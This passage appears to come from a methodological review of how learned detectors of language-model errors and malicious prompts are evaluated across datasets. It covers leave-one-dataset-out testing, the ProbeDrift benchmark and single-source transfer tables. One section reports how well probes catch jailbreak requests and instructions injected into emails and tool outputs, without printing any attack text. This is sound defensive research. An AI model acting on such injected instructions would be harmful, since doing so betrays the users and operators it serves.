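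The researcher can legitimately choose settings in several ways. The simplest is to hold back some examples from each training dataset and pick the settings that work best on those, but this favours settings that suit familiar data. Another is to run a second leave-one-dataset-out test inside each fold. With TriviaQA set aside, the researcher leaves out each of the other four datasets in turn, picks the settings with the best average score, and then trains on all four. This imitates the real task more closely but takes more computation, since 17 datasets require 136 detectors for every setting tried, one for each pair of datasets left out.

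The inner test can do worse than the simple method. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ordinary training averaged 63.8% accuracy with the inner test and 67.0% with the simple method, though about four-fifths of the difference came from Colored MNIST. A third option is to keep one more dataset only for choosing settings, as *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) did with a validation set that differed from both the training and the test data.

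Preparing the features can also leak information from the test dataset. SATMD, for example, measures distance from the average hidden state of good answers. If the researcher computes that average once over all datasets, it includes answers from the test dataset. The researcher therefore has to recompute the average in every fold, using only the training datasets.

### Where the method came from

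Tests across datasets became prominent in computer vision. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to guess which of twelve popular datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, although the creators of most of these datasets had aimed for as much variety as possible. Torralba and Efros then tested single-source transfer by training a car classifier on each of six datasets with labelled cars and testing it on all six. Average precision, a measure of ranking quality, was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they didn't.

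Researchers in domain generalisation train on several domains, such as picture styles, cameras or hospitals, and test on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and trained on the others, for seven image collections and nine training methods, which took 45,900 neural networks. No method beat ordinary training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point, whichever way they chose the settings. They use the name "leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" only for the inner test used to choose settings, but their outer test has the same design.

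Koh and colleagues assembled ten datasets, each containing data that differ in ways that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from different hospitals. A tumour classifier was right on 93.2% of new images from its training hospitals and 70.3% of images from another hospital. Koh and colleagues also explain that accuracy can drop because the new images are harder. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count. A wheat detector trained in Europe might do badly in North America for this reason, and one trained in North America might do no better there.

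To separate the two causes, a researcher needs two scores on the same test data, one with similar data in training and one without. For the wheat images, these were 63.3% and 49.6%, so most or all of that difference comes from the change of region. Comparing scores on different test data can be misleading. Torralba and Efros's classifier for people, trained on the PASCAL dataset, scored 20.7% on PASCAL and averaged 27.1% on the other five datasets. The average was higher because two of those five were much easier.

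Medical statisticians call the method internal-external cross-validation and use it for models that predict a patient's risk from data collected in several hospitals, countries or studies. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021) describes the same loop of fitting the model on K − 1 groups of patients, testing it on the remaining group, and repeating. *Developing clinical prediction models* mentions an application that left out whole countries, using data on HIV patients from Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes another, which examined heart-failure predictions for 871,687 people across 225 general practices in England.

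A medical model usually has to pass a test on outside patients, often from a single study. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* recommends leaving out each group in turn instead, because one study cannot show how much performance varies from place to place. Testing an error detector on one new dataset has the same problem.

### The gap on 105,000 prompts

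Fomin measures most clearly how far the two kinds of test differ, but its detectors flag malicious prompts, not model errors. Some malicious prompts ask for harmful information or try to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules. Others hide instructions in an email or another text the model has to process. The harmless prompts include ordinary questions and emails from the company Enron. Whether a prompt is malicious doesn't depend on the model that receives it, whereas an error label does, so the gap may be a different size for error detectors.

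The detector is a logistic regression on the last-layer hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. The 17 datasets, with Mosscap and Gandalf merged into one, contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

Fomin first ran five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUROC was 0.996, and it was 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. Under leave-one-dataset-out testing, it fell to 0.912, which means the share of malicious–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8%.

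Cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing cover the same prompts, so harder test data can't explain this fall. A shortage of training data can't explain it either, because cross-validation trains on about 84,000 prompts at a time and leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on at least 90,000.

The gap appeared with all four models that Fomin compared:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
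|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four detectors have very similar cross-validation scores, and the Qwen detectors score higher than the Llama detector, even though it does much better on new datasets. These results contain one of the leaks described above. Fomin reports choosing the layer and token position for each model by average accuracy on the held-out datasets. The scores in the third column may therefore be somewhat too high, and the true gaps larger.

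For the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin also gives the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B detector with and without the dataset in training:

| Dataset | Malicious | Dataset in training | Dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
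| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |

The two accuracies for a dataset come from different samples of it, so small gaps between them could be due to chance, such as a gap of 2.5 points on Deepset, whose test set has only 116 prompts. The gaps of 16 points and more are far too large for that. The in-domain scores are also a poor predictor of which datasets will have large gaps. Mosscap has the highest in-domain score of the six and one of the largest gaps.

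### One pooled score or seventeen separate ones

Fomin reports accuracy for each held-out dataset, and a single AUROC computed from the predictions of all the folds together, because AUROC is undefined for 11 of the 17 datasets. AUROC compares positive examples with negative ones, and these datasets contain only one kind. Six are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless.

Accuracy can be computed on a dataset with only one class, but what it measures depends on the class. On a malicious dataset it is the share of attacks caught, and on a harmless one it is the share of prompts not flagged. Both depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, but we can't tell from this figure whether it ranked them below harmless prompts or gave all prompts low scores.

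The pooled AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but it combines scores from 17 detectors that may use different scales. For example, two folds might have four examples each. In the first, the positive examples score 0.9 and 0.8 and the negative ones 0.7 and 0.6. In the second, the positive examples score 0.4 and 0.3 and the negative ones 0.2 and 0.1. Each detector ranks its own examples perfectly. When the folds are pooled, though, the second fold's positive examples score below the first fold's negative ones, so only 12 of the 16 positive-negative pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Pooling can also raise the AUROC, as it did for ReDeEP because of the different error rates in RAGTruth. Fomin's best thresholds range from 0.01 to 0.73, which suggests that the detectors' scales did differ.

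Which dataset is left out can shift the scale of the scores. Holding out Mosscap removes about 10,000 malicious prompts and lowers the malicious share of the training data from 47% to 41%. Holding out Enron removes 10,000 harmless prompts and raises the share to 52%. An unsure classifier tends to predict the average of its training labels, so it would give lower scores to Mosscap, which is malicious, and higher scores to Enron, which is harmless, the reverse of what it should do.

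*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) demonstrated this effect for tests that omit one example at a time. On random data, where a fair test should give an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. The paper's remedy is to delete training examples of the class opposite to the omitted example's until every training set has the same class balance. Fomin instead gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of the bias.

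Pooled and separate scores can lead to different conclusions about which detector to use. Fomin also trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units. Its pooled AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the logistic regression. But at a threshold of 0.5, the network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets, equally accurate on two and less accurate on four. Its average accuracy was lower mostly because of one dataset, LLMail, where it caught 45.8% of the attacks and the logistic regression caught 71.4%. A developer who expects attacks by email has good reason to prefer the logistic regression, but for other uses the choice is less clear than it seems from the pooled scores.

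High accuracy on easy datasets can also hide failures in the average. The logistic regression was right on 81.8% of all held-out prompts, but this combines about 93% on the five harmless datasets, which supply 39% of the prompts, with about 75% on the other twelve. On two of the harmless datasets, Dolly and OpenOrca, it was right on 99.6% and 98.0%. Such data leaves hardly any room for a gap, and including more of it would raise the average without making the detector better at catching attacks. The Qwen-3.5-2B detector had a pooled AUROC of 0.829 but caught none of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions in the output of software tools. The Llama-3.1-8B detector caught 98.9% of them.

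If a single average is needed, someone has to decide how much each dataset counts. Averaging over prompts lets BIPIA, with 15,000, count for more than 37 times as much as HarmBench, with 400. Averaging over datasets treats them equally and gives 80.6% in place of 81.8%. de Jong and colleagues reject a simple average because a score from a small group is less precise. They recommend a random-effects meta-analysis, which weights each score by

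1 / (sampling variance of the score + variance between groups)

In Fomin's data, the differences between datasets are much larger than the sampling errors, so the weights would be nearly equal and the result close to the simple average over datasets. This method would matter more with a few small datasets, but de Jong and colleagues warn that estimates of the variance between groups are unreliable with fewer than ten groups.

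The separate scores are therefore the main result. To help readers interpret them, each should come with the dataset's size, its share of positive examples and, as Koh and colleagues recommend, the in-domain score. AUROC can usually be computed for an error detector on each dataset, because the model gets some answers right and some wrong in most of them. It becomes unreliable when one class is very small, as in RAGTruth, where 95% of LLaMA-2 13B's restaurant overviews contained errors.

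### Do one-class datasets cause the gap?

The gap may be due more to this collection of datasets than to detectors in general. If every prompt in Mosscap is malicious, a detector that recognises Mosscap's style can label its prompts correctly without having learned to recognise attacks. This raises its score in cross-validation, but not in leave-one-dataset-out testing. The gap might be much smaller if every dataset contained both malicious and benign prompts.

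Fomin tested this using only the mixed datasets. One of the six, BIPIA, is 95% malicious and so nearly one-class. On the other five, accuracy was 12.5 points lower under leave-one-dataset-out testing than under cross-validation, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points. The drop is clearly not zero, but it can't be compared directly with the 8.4 points for all datasets, which is a difference in AUROC.

The 12.5-point gap may come from a different run than the main results. Fomin reports a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but the main results put accuracy on the six held-out datasets at about 74%, so even perfect cross-validation accuracy would give a gap of only about 26 points. The 12.5-point figure can be checked against the official test sets, which four of the five mixed datasets have. The average gap for those four, weighted by dataset size, is about 15 points, which is reasonably close.

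Jayavibhav is the most informative case. Half of its prompts are malicious, so a detector that only recognised the dataset would be right 50% of the time. With Jayavibhav in its training data, the detector was right 94.5% of the time, so it must have learned to tell malicious prompts from benign ones within the dataset. When trained on only the other 16 datasets, it lacked much of that ability.

The objection still has some force, because Fomin removed the one-class datasets from the comparison but not from the training data. A detector can still learn misleading associations from them that lower its score on a mixed dataset. Enron may be an example of how this happens. When its harmless emails are held out, most of the remaining emails are attacks from LLMail and BIPIA, and the detector flags 17% of Enron's messages. Measuring how much of the gap comes from such associations would require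 repeating the test with only mixed datasets in training.

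## Testing at increasing distance from the training data

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the training data still comes from many sources, and some of them usually involve the same task as the held-out dataset. A developer may have far less data, such as one labelled set of medical questions for a product that will summarise chats. In *Hidden Failures in Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes on different combinations of data to measure how well detectors perform as the training data becomes less similar to the test data. Their benchmark, ProbeDrift, compares an in-domain test with four kinds of out-of-domain test.

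### Five training sets for every test set

ProbeDrift tests detectors on six datasets. SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and CoQA have short answers, about two words on average. The other three have average answer lengths of 21 to 54 words. PubMedQA asks about biomedical research, and XSum and CNN/DailyMail consist of news articles to summarise. For each test dataset, Stacey and colleagues train every detector in five ways:

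- In-domain: 1,800 examples from the test dataset's own training data.
- Leave-one-out: 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, which mix question answering and summarisation.
- One dataset, same task: 1,800 examples from a single other dataset. For question answering this is MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and for summarisation it is SamSum, a set of chat conversations.
- Several datasets, different task: 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets when the test is question answering, or 300 from each of six question-answering datasets when the test is summarisation.
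- One dataset, different task: 1,800 examples from SamSum when the test is question answering, or from MedQUAD when it is summarisation.

The test answers are the same in all five settings, so a lower score can't be due to harder questions. AlignScore measures the quality of each answer in both training and testing. The results are PRRs, where 0 means no better than rejecting answers at random.

The total of 1,800 training examples also stays the same. Without this limit, the leave-one-out detector could have trained on nine full datasets and the in-domain detector on only one. The extra data might then have made up for some of the distance, making the two effects impossible to separate. But a developer with nine labelled datasets wouldn't discard most of the data, so the leave-one-out scores might be lower than that developer would get.

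To check this, Stacey and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the training data for SAPLMA on three of the test datasets, SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. With four times as much data, the leave-one-out score for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.36 to 0.40 and the in-domain score from 0.59 to 0.62, leaving the gap almost unchanged. When the training data came from several datasets of a different task, the score fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with twice the data but was 0.32 with four times as much. This drop and recovery has no obvious cause other than chance, so small differences between ProbeDrift's out-of-domain scores deserve little weight.

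### Short answers

The table gives average PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B on the three short-answer datasets:

| Detector | In-domain | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| UHead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
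| MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

MSP involves no training, so its score is the same whatever the training data. It gives a user who rejects suspect answers 57% of the improvement that a perfect detector would bring. A SAPLMA probe raises this to 63% if it is trained on the dataset it is tested on, but lowers it to between 26% and 46% if the training data comes from elsewhere. Labelling 1,800 short answers to train a probe therefore gains a developer at most 6 points over MSP and risks losing 11 to 31.

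UHead, the attention-based detector in the table, is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*. Its inputs are the attention weights from each new token to the few tokens before it and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. UHead matches SAPLMA in-domain but loses almost three-quarters of its score in the leave-one-out test. Shelmanov and colleagues built it to check single claims within a longer text, whereas ProbeDrift applies it to whole answers, which may put it at a disadvantage. But this can't explain the drop, since the in-domain test also uses whole answers.

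HUQ-SATRMD is a hybrid that uses MSP alone for answers that resemble the training data and combines MSP with the distance-based detector SATRMD for answers that don't. The learned part therefore affects the score only where its training helps least. In the leave-one-out test the hybrid does about as well as SAPLMA, but after training on MedQUAD alone it is slightly worse than random. The hybrid built by Stacey and colleagues relies on MSP for unfamiliar answers and doesn't have this problem.

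SAPLMA with the middle layer is the most robust of the seven purely learned detectors in ProbeDrift. The seven detectors average 0.50 in-domain, 0.22 in the leave-one-out test and 0.10 or less in the other three settings. Of the earlier methods that Stacey and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B, only HUQ-SATMD, a close relative of the hybrid in the table, beat MSP outside its training data. It scored 0.59 in the leave-one-out test, against 0.57 for MSP.

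The case for training a detector is even weaker with Google's Gemma-2-9B. On its short answers, MSP scores 0.64, while SAPLMA scores only 0.58 even in-domain, and 0.35, 0.11, 0.30 and 0.21 in the other tests, in the order of the table. UHead scores slightly higher than MSP in-domain, at 0.66, and does better in the leave-one-out test than it does with Llama, at 0.34, but it falls to −0.11 after training on several summarisation datasets. HUQ-SATRMD nearly matches MSP in the leave-one-out test, at 0.62. The ranking of the learned detectors thus depends on the model, but with both models, a developer who can't label data from the target source has little reason to choose any of them over MSP.

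The drop on short answers also appears, with somewhat different figures, when answers are scored by word overlap, exact matching or a GPT-5 judge, so the choice of AlignScore doesn't explain it.

### Why the scores do not fall steadily

Stacey and colleagues arrange the settings from nearest to farthest, but SAPLMA's scores don't follow that order. A probe trained on question answering with MedQUAD does worse on question answering (0.26) than a probe trained only on summaries (0.35 or 0.32). The results for each dataset help to explain this. They are for Llama-3.1-8B and the middle-layer SAPLMA probe:

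| Test dataset | In-domain | Leave-one-out | MedQUAD | Three summarisation datasets | SamSum | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| CoQA | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The scores fall at every step only on TriviaQA. On SciQ and CoQA, MedQUAD is the worst training set. It counts as the same task because it consists of questions and answers, but Vazhentsev and colleagues class it with the datasets that have long, free-form answers. The probe is therefore trained on whole explanations and then tested on answers of one to three words.

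Whether the model is given a source text may also matter. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe SciQ and CoQA as reading comprehension, in which the model finds the answer in a passage. Summarisation also supplies a text, while MedQUAD and TriviaQA mostly require the model to recall facts. This difference would explain why MedQUAD is a good substitute for the leave-one-out mix on TriviaQA but a poor one on SciQ and CoQA. The explanation is a guess, because there are only three test datasets and one example of each kind of training set.

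Most steps between the settings change several things at once. Going from the leave-one-out mix to MedQUAD cuts the sources from nine to one and removes all the short answers. Going from MedQUAD to the three summarisation datasets changes the task and adds two sources. The settings are therefore ordered from near to far by how much the training data nominally has in common with the test data, and nobody measured the actual distance.

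Two comparisons separate the effects of variety and task more clearly. Training on SamSum alone gave an average score of 0.32, and training on the three summarisation datasets together, which differs mainly in variety, gave 0.35. More variety within the wrong task therefore helped very little. The second comparison is between two single datasets, MedQUAD, which has the right task, and SamSum, which has the wrong one. The right task didn't improve the average score. Developers therefore can't assume that a dataset with the same task label as their product is suitable for training.

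The average of 0.46 obscures a difference between SciQ and CoQA. In the leave-one-out test, the probe lost only 0.06 on SciQ and matched MSP. Adding question-answering data to the training mix did not help on CoQA (0.32 with the leave-one-out mix, 0.33 with summaries only).

### Long answers

A developer who doubts a probe can use MSP instead on short answers, but not on long ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the middle-layer SAPLMA probe averages 0.32 in-domain on PubMedQA, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. In the other four settings it scores 0.03, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.04, which is close to rejecting answers at random. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe also averages 0.32 in-domain and never exceeds 0.10 on unfamiliar data. MSP is no better, averaging −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma.

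Training on a dataset similar to the test dataset did not help. MedQUAD and PubMedQA both contain medical questions with long answers, yet a probe trained on MedQUAD scored 0.06 on PubMedQA, compared with 0.39 for a probe trained on PubMedQA itself. Training on summaries gave a score of 0.19, higher than training on MedQUAD.

MSP does poorly on long answers partly because it penalises length. Some of Llama's PubMedQA answers are just yes or no, and AlignScore rates these low because they lack the explanation in the reference answer. MSP is likely to rate them as safe because they are short, which would make its ranking worse.

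Other training-free detectors do slightly better. Two methods that compare the meaning of several sampled answers average 0.10 for Llama, and semantic entropy averages 0.04. Perplexity reaches 0.24 on CNN/DailyMail with Llama, equal to the in-domain probe, but only 0.01 with Gemma. On PubMedQA, it scores −0.04 with Llama and 0.20 with Gemma. A developer with labelled test data could pick the method that works for a given model and dataset, but could also train a probe.

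Hybrid detectors were no more dependable. In the leave-one-out test on long answers, HUQ-SATRMD scored 0.30 with Llama, by far the best result of any detector there, but 0.03 with Gemma.

The training data might have been too small or too coarsely labelled for long answers, so Stacey and colleagues also tried the probes that Obeso and colleagues had published, which come with small added weights inside the model. These probes were trained on 10,000 examples, some of them from TriviaQA, with a label for every name, date and citation. They scored between −0.05 and 0.01 on ProbeDrift's long answers and averaged 0.38 on short answers. Their score on TriviaQA was 0.37, which is surprisingly low for a dataset included in their training.

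Obeso and colleagues had reported much better results, both on LongFact and on other datasets. On HealthBench, a set of health questions absent from the training data, the probes with added weights had AUROCs above 0.89, compared with about 0.65 for a training-free entropy score. On TriviaQA, the probes' AUROC was above 0.96.

These findings are compatible because the two groups used the same probes for different tasks. Obeso and colleagues trained them to judge one name or date at a time, while ProbeDrift scores the whole answer at once against a reference. A summary can contain only real people and real dates and still misreport the article. The near-zero scores are therefore good evidence that these probes don't work for judging whole summaries, but weak evidence of how well they detect invented names in a new kind of text.

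AlignScore may also explain part of the weak performance. When a GPT-5 judge rated the PubMedQA answers instead, the leave-one-out probe scored 0.32 rather than 0.04. The finding that probes fail on unfamiliar long answers is therefore less certain than the finding that they fall behind MSP on short ones.

### Choices that in-domain tests hide

The builder of a probe has to decide which layer to read and how to turn the hidden states of several tokens into one input. In-domain tests give hardly any guidance on either decision. Stacey and colleagues compared the options with six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Falcon and Qwen families. The scores are average PRRs on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, and "different task" means training on several datasets of the other task:

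| Input to the SAPLMA probe | In-domain | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average of answer tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, average of answer tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last answer token only | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Based on the in-domain scores alone, the last layer would be a reasonable choice, since it scores only 0.04 below the middle layer. With training data from a different task, the gap is 0.15, three-quarters of the middle layer's score. The gap is even larger for Llama-3.1-8B, where the middle layer scores 0.30 and the last scores −0.10. Layers well before the middle also do badly. Twelve layers before it, the average score is 0.42 in-domain and 0.06 in the leave-one-out test.

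The best layer varies by model. In the leave-one-out test with Qwen-2.5-3B, the middle layer scored 0.09, the last layer scored 0.22, and a layer eight past the middle scored highest, at 0.34. That layer also had the best in-domain score for this model, 0.67 against 0.61 for the middle, so an in-domain test would have identified it. In OLMo-2-7B, the middle layer was the best in all three settings. The middle layer is a sound default for an untested model, but another layer may score higher.

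Similarly, averaging over the answer's tokens barely improves the score in-domain or in the leave-one-out test, but more than doubles it when the training data comes from a different task. A leave-one-out test alone would therefore not have shown the benefit. With training data from a different task, all six models do better with the average, although Falcon-7B improves by only 0.01.

An experiment with random tokens suggests why. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that read one randomly chosen token of the answer scored 0.41 in-domain, while a probe that read the last token scored 0.58. After training on a different task, the random-token probe scored higher, at 0.24 compared with 0.16. The last token evidently carries much information that is useful only within a dataset. Including the prompt's tokens in the average lowers the in-domain score from 0.59 to 0.38 and the leave-one-out score from 0.36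 to 0.05.

The kind of feature also matters. Shelmanov and colleagues preferred attention to hidden states because they expected hidden states to encode too much about the subject and to overfit. When they compared inputs for UHead, attention with token probabilities scored 64.2 on their measure and hidden states scored 58.2, but they both trained and tested on biographies. ProbeDrift gives the opposite result for unfamiliar tasks. With the SAPLMA network, and with negative scores counted as zero, attention to the previous token matched middle-layer hidden states in the leave-one-out test (both 0.32) but scored lower after training on a different task (0.16 against 0.28).

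The most striking drop was for token probabilities. As input to a trained probe, they scored 0.43 in-domain but 0.04 when the probe was trained on a different task. MSP, which simply multiplies the token probabilities, averages more than 0.4 on the same three datasets if its negative scores are also counted as zero. The token probabilities were therefore still informative on the unfamiliar data, but the probe had learned to use them in a way that suited summaries and worked less well here than MSP's product.

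The design of the classifier made less difference. Stacey and colleagues tested SAPLMA's network, smaller and larger versions of it, UHead's transformer and a linear regression on middle-layer hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, SAPLMA's network scored 0.29 in the leave-one-out test and 0.25 after training on a different task. In the same two tests, a linear regression trained in small steps scored 0.24 and 0.26, and UHead's one-layer transformer scored 0.26 and 0.21.

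The method of fitting the linear regression does affect the scores, which fell to 0.12 and 0.05 when Stacey and colleagues solved for the best weights directly. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations, more than twice the number of training examples, so a direct solution can reproduce every training label, including any noise in the labels. Training in small steps tends to stop before the weights fit the labels that closely.

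On PubMedQA, where the answers are long, every layer and every classifier design that Stacey and colleagues tried had a negative score in the leave-one-out test, averaged over Llama and Gemma.

### How earlier papers reached conflicting conclusions

To find out why many papers had called probes robust despite their large losses on unfamiliar data, Stacey and colleagues reviewed 16 papers on learned detectors published from 2024 onwards. Three contained no out-of-domain test. No two of the other thirteen used the same combination of out-of-domain datasets, so their results can't be compared directly. Stacey and colleagues report that 54% of the thirteen tested only one kind of shift, but their table marks six, which is 46%. None of the thirteen tested all three kinds: leaving one dataset out, training on a single dataset of the same task, and training only on other tasks.

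Many papers also left out strong baselines. Six of the thirteen did not include a training-free detector based on token probabilities, and eight did not include a simple probe on a middle layer. These were the two best baselines on ProbeDrift's short answers. Seven papers presented a method that beat every baseline they included, on average, in out-of-domain tests, but by Stacey and colleagues' count, none of the seven included both of these. A method that beats the baselines in its own paper can therefore still be worse than MSP.

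The work of Shelmanov and colleagues illustrates how much a detector's apparent robustness depends on the kind of shift tested. They trained UHead on biographies written by Mistral 7B, tested it on seven other subjects, such as cities, films and historical events, and called it "highly robust". But the prompts had the same form throughout, for example asking for the history of a city instead of the life of a person. GPT-4o also divided all the answers into single claims and labelled each one.

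The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a random detector's expected score equals the share of claims that are false. On cities, UHead scored 0.49, the best training-free detector 0.37 and chance 0.21. On events, the scores were 0.37, 0.17 and 0.11, in the same order. UHead beat the training-free detectors on all seven subjects. Even SAPLMA beat them on five, tied on one and lost narrowly on one.

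The claim of robustness is justified for a change of subject. A further test suggests that this change is small for UHead, because adding the other six subjects to its training data improved its score on the seventh by at most 0.02. ProbeDrift also varies answer length, prompt form and task, and there UHead does far worse than MSP on short answers. Either paper alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how UHead behaves in general.

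Vazhentsev and colleagues claimed "strong generalization" for their detectors on the basis of a leave-one-out test with Llama-3.1-8B. They held out five datasets in turn, each time training on 400 examples from each of ten other datasets and testing on the one held out. The hybrid detector HUQ-SATRMD had the best average rank, 1.71, and MSP came second with 2.29, but ranks don't show the size of the differences. On the five scores for SamSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, the two were within 0.04 of each other, and MSP was ahead on three. HUQ-SATRMD's lead comes from SciQ, where it scored 0.64 against 0.58, and above all from MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where it scored 0.77 against 0.41.

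ProbeDrift uses MMLU only for training. On its short-answer datasets, HUQ-SATRMD performed worse than MSP in the leave-one-out test with Llama and failed after training on MedQUAD alone. The original result was correct for the datasets tested, but it depended heavily on one of them. Vazhentsev and colleagues had not tried a larger shift, though they warn against relying on their detectors far from the training data.

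The same detector can get very different scores on the same dataset. SAPLMA scored 0.09 on SciQ in the leave-one-out test of Vazhentsev and colleagues, but 0.57 in ProbeDrift, with the same language model and measure. MSP scored 0.58 in both papers, so the test answers were probably very similar. The training data differed, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because SAPLMA's in-domain scores on SciQ were also far apart, at 0.39 and 0.63.

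The two groups must have built the probe differently, but they disagree about how. Vazhentsev and colleagues write that they used the middle layer for SAPLMA, while Stacey and colleagues list them among those who used the last layer. If Vazhentsev and colleagues describe their own method correctly, their paper included both of the demanding baselines and is an exception among the seven. Their weak version of SAPLMA made the new detectors look better, and a reader of their paper would have concluded that plain probes are useless on new data. Stacey and colleagues recommend that researchers reuse existing out-of-domain test sets, which would make such discrepancies easier to notice.

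## Detectors trained on a single dataset

Two of ProbeDrift's settings train on a single dataset, always MedQUAD or SamSum. Because results depend so much on this choice, other researchers train on each of their datasets in turn and test every detector on all of them. This is single-source transfer, which Torralba and Efros used for images. The scores fill a square table, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set.

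### How to read a train-by-test table

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical language models, contains a small example. MedMCQA and MedQA are collections of multiple-choice exam questions. PubMedQA has one part with machine-made questions and another that experts labelled. These are the detection scores for the model BioMistral-7B, where higher is better:

| Trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, machine-made | PubMedQA, expert-labelled |
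|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | **0.722** | 0.614 | 0.632 | 0.491 |
| MedQA | 0.647 | **0.661** | 0.774 | 0.551 |
| PubMedQA, machine-made | 0.499 | 0.474 | **0.954** | 0.737 |
| PubMedQA, expert-labelled | 0.539 | 0.494 | 0.764 | **0.868** |

The diagonal, in bold, holds the in-domain scores, and the other twelve cells are transfers. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, define the transfer gap for K datasets as

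gap = average of the K diagonal cells − average of the K(K − 1) other cells

In this example, the gap is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Each test dataset has the same weight in both averages, so it can't come from some datasets being harder than others.

Single scores are easier to misread, so it is safer to compare a transfer score with the others in its column, which are for the same test dataset. The MedQA detector scores higher on the machine-made questions (0.774) than on MedQA itself (0.661), but a detector trained on the machine-made questions scores 0.954 on them, which is 0.18 higher than the MedQA detector. Transfer also depends on the direction and the language model. The detector trained on the machine-made questions scores only 0.474 on MedQA, and with Meditron-7B, another medical model, the MedQA detector scored 0.496 on the machine-made questions.

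A training set that gives a high in-domain score can still produce a detector that transfers poorly. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses three collections of factual questions to test detectors that read a small selection of a model's neurons. For Gemma 3 4B, the detector trained on BioASQ (biomedical questions) had the highest in-domain AUROC, 0.969, but the lowest transfer scores, 0.626 and 0.646. The detector trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open, slightly higher than the 0.702 of the detector trained on NQ-Open itself.

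The detectors in that study did better than chance in all six transfers. Vaddi and Vaddi built similar detectors for six much more varied tasks, including legal cases, moral judgements and finding vulnerable code. Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.783 in-domain and 0.563 after transfer.

Results for detectors trained on one dataset can also vary widely with the test dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues' detectors fell to about chance when transferred between RAGTruth and SQuAD. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), however, probes trained only on RAGTruth scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, depending on which of four models supplied the hidden states. On HaluEval's summaries they scored 0.643 to 0.704, although RAGTruth also contains summaries. HaluEval's wrong answers, which ChatGPT wrote, may be unusually easy to detect. The scores on the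 questions would be easier to interpret if compared with those of a probe trained on HaluEval.

### The difference from leave-one-dataset-out

With six datasets, a leave-one-dataset-out test trains each detector on five, while single-source transfer trains it on one. Detectors tend to score higher in the leave-one-dataset-out test, as SAPLMA did on ProbeDrift's short answers, because they train on more varied data and usually more of it.

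The two designs suit different developers. A single-source test tells someone with one labelled dataset how well a detector trained on it will work on other datasets, and the table can also show which dataset would be the best to start with. For someone who can train on several datasets, a single-source test underestimates how well their detector will work on new ones.

"Leave-one-out" can mean either design, as it does in ProbeDrift and *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, so readers have to check how many datasets the researchers trained on.

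### Six datasets and four models

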